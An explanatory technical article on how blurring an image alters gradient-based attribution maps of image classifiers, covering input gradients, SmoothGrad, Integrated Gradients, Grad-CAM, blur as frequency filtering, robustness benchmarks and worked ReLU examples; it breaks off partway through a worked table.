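# Why blurring disturbs gradient-based attribution maps

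## Input gradients, attribution maps and blur

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, with classes such as gazelle, fireboat and goldfinch. An attribution map is an image-sized array that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to one of those outputs. People usually view it as a picture that is bright where the scores are high. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap. Gradient-based attribution methods differentiate the class score and treat the derivatives as a sign of importance, often after further processing.

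Blurring an image changes its gradient-based attribution map, partly because the classifier now receives a different input. How much the map changes, and whether the change is a fault in the map or correctly reflects a change in the classifier's behavior, depends on how the network turns pixels into a score, what the method differentiates, and what kind of blur is applied to what.

### From pixels to a class score

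A classifier receives a colour image as an array of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. In CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, the array is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072 numbers (course notes hosted at UMBC). Here x is the array and f(x) is the score for the class of interest, before the softmax that classifiers commonly use to convert scores into probabilities. A probability can rise just because the scores of rival classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores when they generated images to suit a class.

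The methods below were developed on convolutional networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, presents these networks as a way to exploit the fact that nearby pixels are typically related. The first layer slides many small filters over the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a feature map, an array with one number per position. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 side by side gives zero on a uniform patch of sky and a large positive number where dark turns to bright from left to right.

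Next comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. It acts as a gate that, for the −1, +1 filter, opens at an edge from dark to bright and stays shut at an edge from bright to dark. Pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value, or the average, of each small neighbourhood. Later layers repeat these steps on the feature maps of earlier ones, so a unit deep in the network depends on a wide area of the picture. The final layers combine the resulting feature maps into class scores.

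Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole stack as one nested formula:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, each b is a list of constants, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. Convolution fits the formula because it is a matrix multiplication once the pixels are rearranged, and average pooling is also linear. In a ReLU network of this kind, the only nonlinear steps are therefore the ReLU gates and max-pooling, which acts as a switch by selecting the largest value. If every gate and switch stays in its current position, f is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

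### The input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel value, ∂f/∂xᵢ for each i. Each derivative measures how much the score would change per unit of change in that pixel value, for changes small enough that no gate switches. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Close to any given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a nonlinear deep network by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image.

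Computing them takes a single backward pass. The computer starts at the score and works back towards the pixels with the chain rule, and Simonyan and colleagues spell out what happens at each building block:

- At a convolution, the returning signal passes through the same filter, flipped.
- At a ReLU, it passes if the unit's input was positive on the way forward. A closed gate blocks it.
- At max-pooling, it goes only to the position that held the largest value.

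The filter weights are the same for every picture, so in such a network the picture affects the input gradient only through the state of the gates and switches. Blur can therefore change the gradient only by changing those states.

The backward pass gives three derivatives per pixel, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that this is because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one would give gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

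Input gradients carry some information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used colour segmentation to turn input-gradient maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner got 29.9%, but it had used location labels in training and they had not. Their network was also a weak classifier by later standards, ranking the right class first about 60% of the time, so some of the error may come from misclassification rather than from the maps.

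The maps look speckled, though. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the speckle may come from sharp local changes in the gradient, and they illustrated this with one image. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and moved in tiny steps from the original to the noisy copy. A person cannot tell the two apart, and the model classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply from step to step. This is only one example, but it shows that the input gradient can change a lot under changes nobody can see, so the effect of blurring may not be specific to blur.

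SmoothGrad is their remedy. It is the average of input gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

where ∇f stands for the whole input gradient. On Inception v3, a network of that period, noise at 10–20% of the pixel range looked best, and beyond about 50 copies the maps hardly changed. Smilkov and colleagues judged all this by eye, for want of any ground truth, so "better" in their results means visually coherent. It does not establish faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the model used for the input it received.

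### Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and report that it improves the maps substantially. However, a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its derivative. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which the map never highlights if black is zero. They add that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Some of the map's sharpness therefore comes from the photograph, and blurring the photograph reduces that contribution.

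Both methods also depend on the slope at a single point, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x increases from 0, the output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays constant. Because of this flattening, called saturation, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the input gets no credit for an output it wholly determined.

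Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids it by adding up input gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. The baseline, x′, is a reference image that stands for missing information, often a black one. IG moves in a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the derivatives on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, the difference from the baseline is 2, and the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the change in the output. This follows from a property of IG called completeness. For any baseline, the attributions of all pixels sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. Because a computer has to replace the integral with a finite sum, completeness also serves as a check on that approximation.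 Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article, uses 500 points and advises adding more if the attributions don't sum to the difference in score.

Completeness, however, fixes the total attribution without guaranteeing that the right pixels get the credit. Wang and colleagues warn that axioms of this sort, though desirable, may not suffice for a meaningful explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four other sets of axioms that do single out IG within a class of methods. These results don't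 determine which baseline to use. A pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero attribution, so a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, however much the classifier relied on them.

### Grad-CAM stops at a late layer

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, differentiate with respect to something else entirely. They take the feature maps A¹, A², … of a late convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every entry in them. Averaging those derivatives over all positions in feature map k gives one weight, wₖ. The attribution map is then

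Grad-CAM(x) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

that is, a weighted sum of the feature maps with the negative parts set to zero. The result is coarse: 14 × 14 for VGG and AlexNet, two networks of the time, or 196 cells for the whole picture, which software can enlarge to image size by interpolation. Coarseness did not hurt it at finding objects. On VGG-16 its top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, against 61.1% for input gradients. But Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat", since the stripes are too fine for it.

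Grad-CAM computes gradients only back to that late layer, not to the pixels. Blur can still change the map, because it changes the feature maps and may change their weights. But measurements of Grad-CAM on blurred images are evidence about late layers, and provide only indirect evidence about input gradients.

### What blur does to a pixel

A blur replaces each pixel by an average of its neighbourhood. In a Gaussian blur the average is a weighted one, and MIT's *Blur Filters*, a textbook chapter, gives the weight of a neighbour n pixels across and m pixels down as

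exp(−(n² + m²) / 2σ²)

The software then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one and the picture keeps its overall brightness. The blur width σ is the standard deviation of the weights in pixels. At a distance of 3σ the weight has dropped to about 1% of its central value, and programs usually ignore anything farther out. The effect of a given blur width depends on the image size. A blur with σ = 8 reaches 24 pixels to each side, so it spans an entire CIFAR-10 picture but only softens a large photograph. When Gaussian blurs are applied in succession, the squares of their widths add, so σ = 3 followed by σ = 4 equals a single blur of σ = 5.

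The weights ¼, ½, ¼ are a common approximation to a narrow Gaussian blur. Applied to a row of pixels with a sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, they give 0, 0, ¼, ¾, 1, 1. The first layer's −1, +1 filter gave 1 at the sharp edge, but after blurring it gives at most ½. Blurring leaves flat areas unchanged, so it weakens edges and fine texture, the parts of an image with high spatial frequencies (rapid changes in brightness from place to place).

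Other blurs differ in the shape of the neighbourhood and its weights. A box blur gives every pixel in a rectangle equal weight. Defocus blur occurs when a lens is out of focus and spreads each point of light into roughly a disc. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, smearing the picture along the direction of travel. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the test set ImageNet-C, which includes defocus, motion, frosted-glass and zoom blur.

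### Four uses of blur

Blur has four roles in work on attribution maps, and a result about one may not hold for another. In this section, Gx is the blurred copy of an image x, and A(x) is the map that a method computes for x.

**Blurring the image to be explained** is the main subject. The classifier receives the blurred image Gx instead of x, and the method computes the blurred-input map A(Gx), which is compared with the clean map A(x). Blurring can change the score, the gates and the feature maps together. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) studies this effect on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, with applications such as wearable cameras that protect privacy. As blur increased, task performance and the paper's measure of map faithfulness fell for every network tested, but least for one retrained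 to handle blur.

A map can be faithful without being stable, where stability is how little the map changes when the input changes. If a classifier recognises a cat by its whiskers in a sharp image and by its outline in a blurred one, a faithful map will move from the whiskers to the outline. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, require the map to stay much the same under a minor perturbation that doesn't change the classifier's decision. That seems reasonable for invisible noise, but it is debatable whether a visible blur counts as minor.

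IG can use the blurred copy Gx as the baseline x′ instead of a black image. The photograph being explained stays sharp. The attributions then account for the difference in score between the sharp photograph and its blurred copy, not for the blurred copy's own score.

**Blurring regions to remove evidence** means blurring one part of the image and measuring how far the score falls, which requires no gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* credits Fong and Vedaldi with using blur to represent missing information in images. Deletion tests, which check a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, can also use blur to remove them.

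**Blurring the finished map** applies G to A(x), averaging existing scores without changing the image or the classifier. This can make a speckled map easier to read, but it adds no new information from the network. SmoothGrad also produces smoother maps, but it does so by running the network on every noisy copy of the image and averaging the resulting maps position by position, without mixing the scores of neighbouring pixels. Enlarging a 14 × 14 grid to the size of a photograph is enough to produce the soft blobs of a Grad-CAM map, even if no blur is applied.

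## What blurring removes from an image, and how much classifiers depend on it

We can calculate what a blur removes from a photograph, but finding out how much a classifier depended on that detail takes experiments, and the results vary with the network and the task. Both matter for attribution maps, because if the classifier relied on the removed detail, a faithful map has to change.

### Blur as a filter on spatial frequencies

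*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) defines Gaussian blur as a convolution, the operation of a network's first layer, here with weights fixed in advance. For a single row of pixels,

(Gx)(p) = Σ g(q) x(p − q)

where p is a position in the row, q runs over distances to the left and right, and g(q) is the weight at distance q. One row is enough to work with. The two-dimensional Gaussian weight is a horizontal weight times a vertical one, so software can blur all the rows first and then all the columns.

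Suppose the brightness along the row rises and falls as a wave, cos(ωp). The frequency ω is in radians per pixel, so the pattern repeats every 2π/ω pixels. Now take the two neighbours at distance q on either side of p. By a standard identity,

cos(ω(p − q)) + cos(ω(p + q)) = 2 cos(ωq) cos(ωp)

so the pair contributes the original wave again, multiplied by a number that does not depend on p. Adding up all the pairs, and the pixel itself, gives the original wave times Σ g(q) cos(ωq). For Gaussian weights with σ of about a pixel or more, that sum is very nearly

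exp(−σ²ω²/2)

Blurring reduces the wave's height but doesn't change its period or position. Any row of pixels is a sum of such waves, and blurring the row gives the same result as blurring each wave and adding them up, so this factor describes the whole effect except near the image borders. The table gives the fraction of a pattern's contrast that remains after blurring.

| Pattern repeats every | σ = 1 pixel | σ = 2 pixels | σ = 4 pixels |
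|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the loss of contrast depends only on the ratio of blur width to period. A pattern loses half its contrast when it repeats about every 5.3σ. Shrinking a blurred photograph to half its size also halves σ.

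A pattern reduced to 0.7% of its original contrast is effectively gone. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so after blurring, a black-and-white wave with a period of 4 pixels would vary by less than one step on either side of grey.

Most of the variation in a photograph, however, comes from coarse patterns. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that the power in natural images falls with the square of the frequency. A blurred photograph can therefore lose nearly all its fine detail while most of its pixels change only a little.

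A box blur can remove some wave patterns completely and swap light and dark in others, which a Gaussian blur never does. With a box 11 pixels wide, a wave that repeats every 11 pixels disappears because every box covers exactly one full cycle. A wave that repeats every 8 pixels keeps about 22% of its contrast, but with light and dark swapped. Results for one kind of blur may therefore not carry over to another, even when the blurred images look about equally soft.

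### Edges outlast texture

If a row of pixels is 0 up to some point and 1 from there on, its blurred value at position p is the sum of the blur weights that fall on the bright side. Moving one pixel to the right adds one more weight, g(p), so neighbouring pixels differ by that amount. Blurring therefore turns the step into a ramp whose slope follows the blur weights.

With σ = 2, the steepest difference between neighboring pixels in the ramp is 0.20, compared with a single difference of 1 at the sharp edge. The differences on either side are 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and the nine central ones make up about 98% of the rise. All the differences still add up to 1, so each side keeps its original brightness a few pixels away from the edge.

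The steepest difference between neighboring pixels across a blurred edge is about 0.4/σ of the edge's full contrast, so doubling the blur width halves it. Texture fades much faster. Going from σ = 2 to σ = 4 takes the edge from 0.20 to 0.10, while a wave that repeats every 8 pixels drops from 29% of its original contrast to 0.7%. Fine texture consists of closely spaced edges that alternate between dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark, and these cancel once blurring makes their ramps overlap, whereas a lone outline has no opposite edge nearby to cancel it.

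Edges, texture and global shape therefore disappear at different blur widths. In a 224 × 224 photograph of a cat 120 pixels across, with hairs that repeat every 4 pixels, blurring at σ = 2 removes the hairs and turns the outline into a ramp about nine pixels wide. Whiskers one pixel thick keep a fifth of their contrast. The silhouette is almost intact and stays recognisable at blur widths several times larger.

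Measurements on real photographs agree with this. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) applied several smoothing filters to 800 ImageNet photographs and compared the results with the originals. Their recognition tests used 224 × 224 images. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 left 39% of the local variance and 31% of the high-frequency energy, their two measures of texture. Edge similarity was still 0.74, where 1 means unchanged, and the correlation of brightness gradients (the pixel-to-pixel slopes in the picture itself) was 0.58. An 11-pixel box blur lowered all four measures further, leaving 15% of the high-frequency energy and a gradient correlation of 0.29.

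### Brightness shifts and noise change the image differently

Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbours, so the −1, +1 filter gives the same output, as long as no pixel is clipped to pure black or pure white. In terms of frequency, the shift changes only the average brightness, ω = 0. A blur preserves that average and generally reduces the differences between neighbours.

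Pixel noise adds detail to an image. If each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise has the same average power at every frequency, and the difference between two neighbouring pixels gains random variation with standard deviation √2 s. Over a blank sky, the −1, +1 filter returns zero without noise. With s = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it returns values of around 0.14 in size, about half of them positive, so ReLU gates open at random across the sky. Blur moves this filter's outputs towards zero, which can close gates in a layer with negative constants.

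Noise also leaves the original detail in the image, so averaging many noisy copies would recover it, while averaging copies with the same blur would not. For both reasons, evidence about noisy images is a poor guide to what blur does. That includes the unstable derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues found along a path to a noisy copy.

### How far accuracy falls

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how well classifiers handle corrupted images. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths, and the classifiers are not trained on these corruptions. A classifier's score for a corruption is its total error over the five strengths as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower is better. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that researchers still use as a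 reference, scored 75 for defocus blur, 78 for motion blur, 80 for zoom blur and 89 for frosted glass blur.

Those scores are ResNet-50's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, not error rates. On clean photographs ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, which gives a score of 55. ResNet-50 scored 57 when brightness was changed, so it kept nearly all its lead, and between 80 and 83 when noise was added. Blur removed roughly half of the lead, and frosted-glass blur removed three quarters. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because both networks fail on badly damaged pictures and the score drifts towards 100. But the benchmark also includes a measure of how far each network's accuracy drops from its own clean accuracy, and the average drop over all the corruptions barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

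Newer networks and training recipes do better. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ImageNet-C score for ResNet-50 of 76.7 with its original training and 66.5 with a modern recipe. ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022, gets 53.6. Its 16% error on clean images would be 37 on this scale, so it still loses a good part of its lead when images are corrupted. These averages combine blur with noise, weather and other corruptions, so the gain on blur alone may be larger or smaller.

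For Gaussian blur specifically, recent figures come from small and specialised tests. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) ran three convolutional networks on 194 photographs and reported macro-F1, an average over the classes of a score that combines missed cases with false alarms (1 is perfect). It blurred the photographs either before or after resizing them for the network:

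| ConvNeXt-Tiny | No blur | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur before resizing | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.814 | 0.756 |
| Blur after resizing | 0.892 | 0.820 | 0.739 | 0.598 |

Resizing presumably shrank the photographs and the blur with them, so the nominal σ = 4 blur in the upper row was much narrower when it reached the network. ResNet-50 showed the same gap at σ = 4, scoring 0.715 when the blur was applied before resizing and 0.522 when it was applied after. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.636 and 0.476. With two classes, scores near 0.5 are close to guessing. The test set is small, and ResNet-50's 0.522 has a standard deviation of 0.1, but all three networks scored lower when the blur was applied after resizing.

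Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, while convolutional networks slide small filters over the image. Transformers have no clear immunity to blur. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared both kinds of network on small images of single cells. The transformers were the most accurate at every blur level, but they also lost the most accuracy as blur increased. All the networks were largely stable up to σ = 0.4 and deteriorated quickly from σ = 0.8, which removes more than half the contrast of a pattern with a period of 4 pixels. The filter itself may explain part of that threshold, since the exponent in its attenuation formula grows with the square of σ, so a small amount of blur removes very little contrast.

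Large models that answer questions about pictures may be less affected by blur. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a blur with σ = 2 lowered the accuracy of four such models by 0 to 4 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the test used only 100 images. They were also preselected as ones that one of the models had answered correctly when sharp.

These numbers depend on a model's training as well as its architecture. Training on blurred images raises accuracy on such images, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found for the transformer ViT-B/16.

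### Which frequencies the classifiers use

A drop in accuracy shows that an image has lost something useful, but not what it lost. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture into a coarse part, with all frequencies up to r cycles per image, and a fine part with the rest. At r = 12, the coarse part lacks only patterns that repeat in less than about 2.7 pixels. To a person, it looks almost the same as the original, while the fine part looks nearly blank.

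Wang and colleagues showed eight pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly both in the original and from the fine part alone, but misclassified from the coarse part. For these pictures, the classification depended on detail that people barely notice. Because the researchers selected the eight pictures, the examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

Their training experiment points the other way. Networks trained only on coarse parts classified 62% of the original test pictures correctly at r = 4 and 77% at r = 16. Networks trained only on fine parts managed 20% at r = 4 and between 9% and 13% at the higher cut-offs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The comparison is a little unfair to the fine parts, which resemble ordinary pictures much less than the coarse parts do, but the coarse content still clearly generalises better. Networks also learned it earlier.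 After one pass through the training pictures, a network already classified about 40% of them correctly from frequencies up to r = 4. Networks seem to add high frequencies later to gain accuracy, and a mild blur removes those frequencies.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) covered frequencies with noise instead of removing them. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its top frequency is twice its bottom one). Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. The bands where a little noise greatly reduces accuracy make up what vision scientists call a channel.

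The human channel was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves (a factor of about 5) for a vision transformer to almost 6 octaves (a factor of about 60) for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. Noise above or below the human channel, which people can disregard, still hurts the networks.

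Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking a frequency band with noise and removing it give different results in people, so their masking results don't support the inference that blur hurts networks by removing high frequencies that people don't use. They put the centre of the human channel typically at 28 to 56 cycles per image, which means periods of 8 down to 4 pixels in their 224 × 224 images. A blur with σ = 2 removes between 71% and 99% of the contrast there, yet blur seldom confuses people. This is probably because people can rely on coarser bands when one is empty, whereas noise actively misleads them. Only removal experiments can show whether networks can also rely on coarser bands.

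### Texture, local shape and outline

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had people and networks classify 1,280 pictures made so that texture and shape belonged to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched either the texture or the shape, the share that matched the shape was 96% for people, 22% for ResNet-50, 17% for VGG-16 and 43% for AlexNet.

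The tendency came from the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, a ResNet-50 trained on the result chose the shape 81% of the time. This network coped worse with blur than one trained on ordinary ImageNet, even though blur removes texture and leaves outlines visible. Its ImageNet-C score, where higher is worse, rose from 75 to 89 for defocus blur and from 80 to 91 for zoom blur, although it improved slightly on frosted glass. Part of the rise reflects lower accuracy on ordinary photographs (60%, down from 76%), but the network still improved on all three kinds of noise. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the painted training images contain too many high frequencies and that the network relies on sharp edges. If so, a network's preference for shape can depend on crisp contours, which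 blur weakens along with texture.

Burgert and colleagues dispute the texture claim itself. They object that the texture in the conflict pictures included contours and colour and filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They also object that a forced choice measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, even though the network might do well without that cue. So they removed one cue at a time. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into tiles and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

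| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on captioned images | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed, and the newer networks lost less. All of them depended far more on local shape. These results are compatible with the conflict experiment, because a network can follow texture when it disagrees with shape and still be able to classify images without it.

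The texture column probably understates how much a Gaussian blur would hurt classification. The bilateral filter mostly preserved local edges, with a gradient correlation of 0.86 with the original photographs, compared with 0.58 for the blur. The photographs were also easy to classify, having been chosen largely because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. A blur with σ = 2 removes texture, which networks can largely do without, but it also starts to remove the local edges they need.

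The balance also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy substantially on all five datasets, perhaps because texture defines classes such as fields and residential areas. On medical images, accuracy fell moderately for some datasets and changed little for others. A blur that has little effect on a classifier of household objects could therefore make a land-use classifier much less accurate.

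Wolff and colleagues come closest to showing how blur changes what a classifier bases its decisions on. They tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained on captioned images, blurring only the test pictures and leaving the model's weights unchanged. On the conflict pictures, its share of shape decisions started at 60% and rose steadily with the blur width. They attribute this to the texture disappearing first, so that the network has to rely on coarse shape. The share counts only answers that match one of the two cues, so it can rise even while more answers match neither.

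Blurring also made the network's mistakes more like people's. At σ = 2.5 on 224 × 224 images, the agreement score between their errors rose from 0.28 without blur to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Beyond a certain blur width, agreement fell again. The same network, with unchanged weights, can therefore use different evidence to classify an image once it is blurred.

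## How blurring changes the input gradient

We can use calculus to work out whether blur also changes a network's input gradient. In this section, g(x) is the input gradient of the class score f at the image x, and B is the blur, written as G in earlier formulas. The clean map is g(x) and the blurred-input map is g(Bx).

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, its gradient g(x) is the weight vector w. The weights don't depend on the picture, so g(Bx) = g(x) = w for any blur B.

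Blurring does change the score, by w·(Bx − x). Suppose a row of pixels is 0 up to pixel 4 and 1 from pixel 5 onwards, and the score is pixel 5 minus pixel 4. A blur with σ = 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.40 but doesn't change the map. Averaging pixels therefore doesn't disturb a gradient by itself. If the map changes, the cause is a nonlinear step between the pixels and the output. The example also shows that an unchanged input gradient doesn't mean the classifier is robust to the blur.

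### Smooth networks

Some networks bend gradually. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, note that vision transformers normally use smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded relative of the ReLU. For a smooth network, the second derivatives describe how the gradient changes. Let H be the matrix with entries ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measure how fast the derivative at pixel i changes as pixel j changes. To first order,

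g(Bx) − g(x) ≈ H(x)(Bx − x)

The vector Bx − x is the detail that the blur removed, with its sign reversed. Replacing H(x) with the average of H along the straight line from x to Bx makes the formula exact. This matters for sharp edges, because a blur with σ = 1 changes each of the two pixels beside a step by 0.30 of the step's contrast, which is not a small change.

For an example where the first-order formula is exact, let the score be half the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, so that H is the same for every image. On the sharp row, the gradient is −1 at pixel 4, +1 at pixel 5 and zero elsewhere. After a blur with σ = 1 it looks like this:

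| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred, σ = 1 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.05 |

The map has become weaker and wider, and its peaks have moved outwards by one pixel.

The formula also implies that a smooth network's map changes little when H times the removed detail is close to zero. This happens if the network ignores fine detail, or if fine detail affects the score only linearly, as in the linear classifier, where the score can fall a lot with no change in the gradient.

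To first order, the largest absolute eigenvalue of H limits how far the gradient can move for a given amount of removed detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this curvature to analyse attacks on attribution maps. For each image, they searched for the small pixel change that rotated the map the most, with a penalty for changing the output. On a scale from 0 for no rotation to about 2 for a complete reversal, the average was 0.61 for a ResNet-50 and 0.11 for a version of the transformer ViT-B/16 with ReLUs. Both models were trained on a small subset of ImageNet, and the ResNet's results varied widely. These worst-case figures don't predict the effect of a blur, because a blur isn't chosen to follow the direction of strongest curvature and usually changes the image much more than an attack does.

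### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network the second derivatives of the score are zero almost everywhere, and the first-order formula predicts no change at all. The changes come in jumps. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) gives the local linear map of such a network as a chain of matrices. For the nested formula of the first section, the chain is

g(x)ᵀ = Wᵐ Dᵐ⁻¹ Wᵐ⁻¹ … D² W² D¹ W¹

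Each W is a weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate in that layer and a 0 for every closed one. If the blur flips no gates, the Ds don't change, so the gradient stays exactly the same.

Suppose blurring an image opens the gate of one ReLU unit. Let v be the derivative of that unit's input with respect to the pixels, and u the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit's output. When the gate opens, the gradient jumps by u times v, but the score doesn't jump because the unit's input is zero at that moment.

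*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that two different sets of open gates give different gradients for all weights except a set of measure zero, provided that every layer has at least one open gate in both cases. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes what can happen when an entire layer outputs zero. Flipping gates elsewhere may then change nothing, in which case several neighbouring regions of image space share a single linear function.

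A ReLU gate flip is the limiting case of curvature in a smooth activation. If each ReLU is replaced with a slightly rounded version, its second derivative is a narrow bump around the threshold. A sharper bend makes the bump taller and narrower, but its area stays at 1 because the slope still rises from 0 when the gate is closed to 1 when it is open. In the limit, all the curvature is at the threshold itself.

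### A worked row of pixels

The same row, 0 up to pixel 4 and 1 from pixel 5, shows how gates move a map. Let the score be

f(x) = Σ ReLU(x[i+1] − x[i] − 0.15)

where the sum runs over the whole row. Each term detects a rise from dark to bright between two neighbours and ignores rises smaller than 0.15. An open gate at position i contributes −1 to the gradient at pixel i and +1 at pixel i+1.

On the sharp row, only the gate at position 4 is open. The blur turns the step into a ramp. Neighbouring pixels on the ramp differ by the blur weights, so the centre gate receives the largest weight and the gates on either side receive smaller ones.

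| Blur width | Open gates | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.85 | −1 at pixel 4, +1 at pixel 5 |
| σ = 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.43 | −1 at pixel 3, +1 at pixel 6 |
| σ = 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.10 | −1 at pixel 3, +1 at pixel 6 |
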